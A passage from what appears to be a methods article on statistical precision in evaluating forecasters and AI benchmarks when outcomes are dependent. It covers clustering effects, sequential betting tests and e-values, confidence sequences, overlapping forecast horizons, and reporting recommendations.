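With ten templates, a ten-point gap between two models could easily be noise. Variants of one template had an intraclass correlation of about 0.74, so increasing the number of variants per template from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

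Pilot data from 15 other questions predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with ten templates as with 100, and the ratio on new questions was 3.52. The basic design effect gives only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100 templates were a large share of those available, so the score with 100 templates varied less than it would have if they had come from a larger pool. The appropriate ratio depends on the claim. If the ten templates come from a larger pool, Qiu recommends widening an ordinary interval by the basic factor of about 2.8.

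Software tasks were much less similar. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, and the ICC within repositories was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. In designs with at least two repositories, results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, and results from three systems were nearly as accurate. A team that has already run a benchmark can therefore plan its next evaluation from the results it has, although the ICC varied a lot between systems.

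A pilot can also help correct the intervals after the test. With ten templates, resampling whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the right score only 85% of the time. With a single repository, resampling never worked because there were no other repositories to resample. Widening the ordinary intervals with the pilot's ICC brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. This correction failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76%.

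### Spreading the test over several periods

Different events in the same months can still share a cause. If the scores on any two questions in a tournament round have a correlation of only 0.01, a single round can never provide more information than 100 independent questions. By the same check as before, detecting a 55% hit rate then takes at least seven rounds with about 730 questions each, or eight rounds with about 330 each. An evaluator who has to estimate the variation between rounds from so few rounds needs somewhat more data. Spreading the questions over separate periods also makes it harder to win by betting on a single event.

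Long market states make the problem worse. In the earlier example, where bull markets last 100 weeks on average and bear markets 50, $V$ is about 66 for a constant call, so detecting a 55% hit rate would take nearly 800 years of weekly forecasts. No schedule of forecasts in one market can avoid this. Other countries' markets could add cycles, but only to the extent that they don't rise and fall together. A more practical choice is to test a narrower claim, such as whether the forecaster predicts changes of state.

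### Looking at a record while it grows

All these sample sizes assume that the evaluator tests the record once, at a size chosen in advance. People often watch a forecaster's record as it grows and report the result when it looks interesting, which raises the chance of a false positive. Someone who runs a two-sided 5% test after every tenth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, rejects a true null about 19% of the time. The rate approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

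Waiting until the end to test can also miss a temporary bias. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary p-value at that point is invalid because the data influenced the decision to test. But if the forecaster waits and the bias reverses in the second half of the year, the full-year test may find nothing. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied sequential tests to real data and detected badly calibrated forecasts during major economic disruptions that full-sample tests often missed.

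These sequential tests treat the evaluation as a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. The bettor starts with one unit of money. After $n$ calls, the bettor has

$$E_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left[1+\lambda_t(h_t-p_0)\right],$$

where $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bet on call $t$ and may depend only on earlier results. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses the same formula to compare language models. Under the null, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every call and reject the null once the bettor has 20 units.

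Suppose the bettor stakes 10% on each call against a null of 50%. A hit multiplies the money by 1.1 and a miss by 0.9. If the 250 calls with 145 hits had been separate next-day forecasts, the bettor would have finished with

$$1.1^{145}\times0.9^{105}\approx15.8,$$

which is not enough to reject, although the ordinary binomial p-value is 0.7%. A stake of 16% would have produced about 25, but choosing the stake after seeing the results would make the game unfair.

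Being able to stop at any time increases the number of calls the evaluator must plan for. With a true hit rate of 55% and stakes of 10%, the bettor's capital reaches 20 after about 600 calls on average. To give the test 80% power, the evaluator must be willing to continue to about 870 calls, compared with 616 for a single test.

The game requires only that each bet is fair given everything that came before, so outcomes can be dependent and the market can be unstable. The same condition makes the binomial test exact. When market states persist, even odds are not fair, so the persistence forecast is the better benchmark.

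Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, extend the idea to score differences between two forecasters. They calculate an interval for each sample size, with a 95% probability that every interval contains its true value. This series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. The scores must have upper and lower limits, but the outcomes can depend on one another in any way. In a comparison of 25,165 baseball forecasts, Las Vegas betting odds were more accurate than FiveThirtyEight, and the intervals excluded zero from about the 10,000th game on. Each interval estimates the average expected difference over the games played so far, so the result is weaker evidence about future seasons.

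When questions are clustered, a betting test needs to place one bet per cluster. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models read price charts, bets on the average score for each independent episode instead of on every pair of charts within the episode.

### Splitting long horizons into separate series

With a 20-day horizon, the windows for Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts overlap, so Tuesday's bet is not fair given Monday's result. Arnold and colleagues, and Choe and Ramdas, divide the forecasts into as many series as there are steps in the horizon. For three-day forecasts made daily, the first series contains days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second days 2, 5, 8, and the third days 3, 6, 9. Windows within a series don't overlap. A separate bettor plays each series, and the evaluator averages the bettors' money.

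Suppose a forecaster gets 10 of 12 three-day calls right, and each bettor stakes 50%, so a hit multiplies the money by 1.5 and a miss by 0.5.

| Days | Hits (1) and misses (0) | Final amount |
|---|---|---:|
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1 1 1 1 | 5.06 |
| 2, 5, 8, 11 | 1 0 1 1 | 1.69 |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1 1 1 0 | 1.69 |
| Average | | 2.81 |

A single bettor on all 12 calls would have had 14.4, and a binomial test would give a p-value of 1.9%. The average of 2.81 is much weaker evidence. Its inverse, 36%, is a valid but conservative p-value if the evaluator had planned to stop after 12 calls.

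Stopping early requires more care because some bets are still open when the evaluator decides to stop, and the evaluator may already be able to tell from the market how they are likely to end. The average remains valid if the evaluator waits for those bets to settle and counts them, which takes up to 19 more days for a 20-day horizon. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) gives an example of the error that can arise when a stopping rule uses information that the bettor ignores. In a game that should leave the bettor with at most 1 unit on average, stopping after five zeros in a row left an average of 1.39.

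Arnold and colleagues also give a rule that allows rejection at any time. The evaluator averages the *highest* amount that each bettor has reached and compares it with the original threshold multiplied by $e\ln H$, where $H$ is the horizon in steps. For 20-day forecasts, the threshold rises from 20 to about 163. At a true hit rate of 55%, a typical series would need about 1,000 calls, or 80 years, to reach it.

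This method protects against any dependence between the series, so it gains little when calls change often and the series are nearly independent. Choe and Ramdas leave powerful betting strategies and tight confidence sequences for long horizons as open problems. For 20-day forecasts, planning a few looks and dividing the 5% among them may be more practical. With four looks, for example, the evaluator would run each test at the 1.25% level with a standard error that allows for overlap.

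### What to publish with a hit rate

Readers can judge a claim of forecasting skill only if they know how the evaluator handled dependence. A useful account would include:

- The horizon, how often the forecaster made calls, and the number of windows that don't overlap. In the running example, these are 20 days, daily and 13.
- The null hypothesis, with the hit rates of the always-up and persistence forecasts on the same outcomes where they apply.
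- The definition of a cluster, the number of clusters, the size of the largest, and the ICC with its source.
- The lag or block length, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results.
- The planned sample size, the number of looks and the rule for stopping.
- The effective sample size next to the raw count. For 250 constant 20-day calls, it is about 17.5.
- The individual calls and outcomes, so that other people can recalculate all of this.
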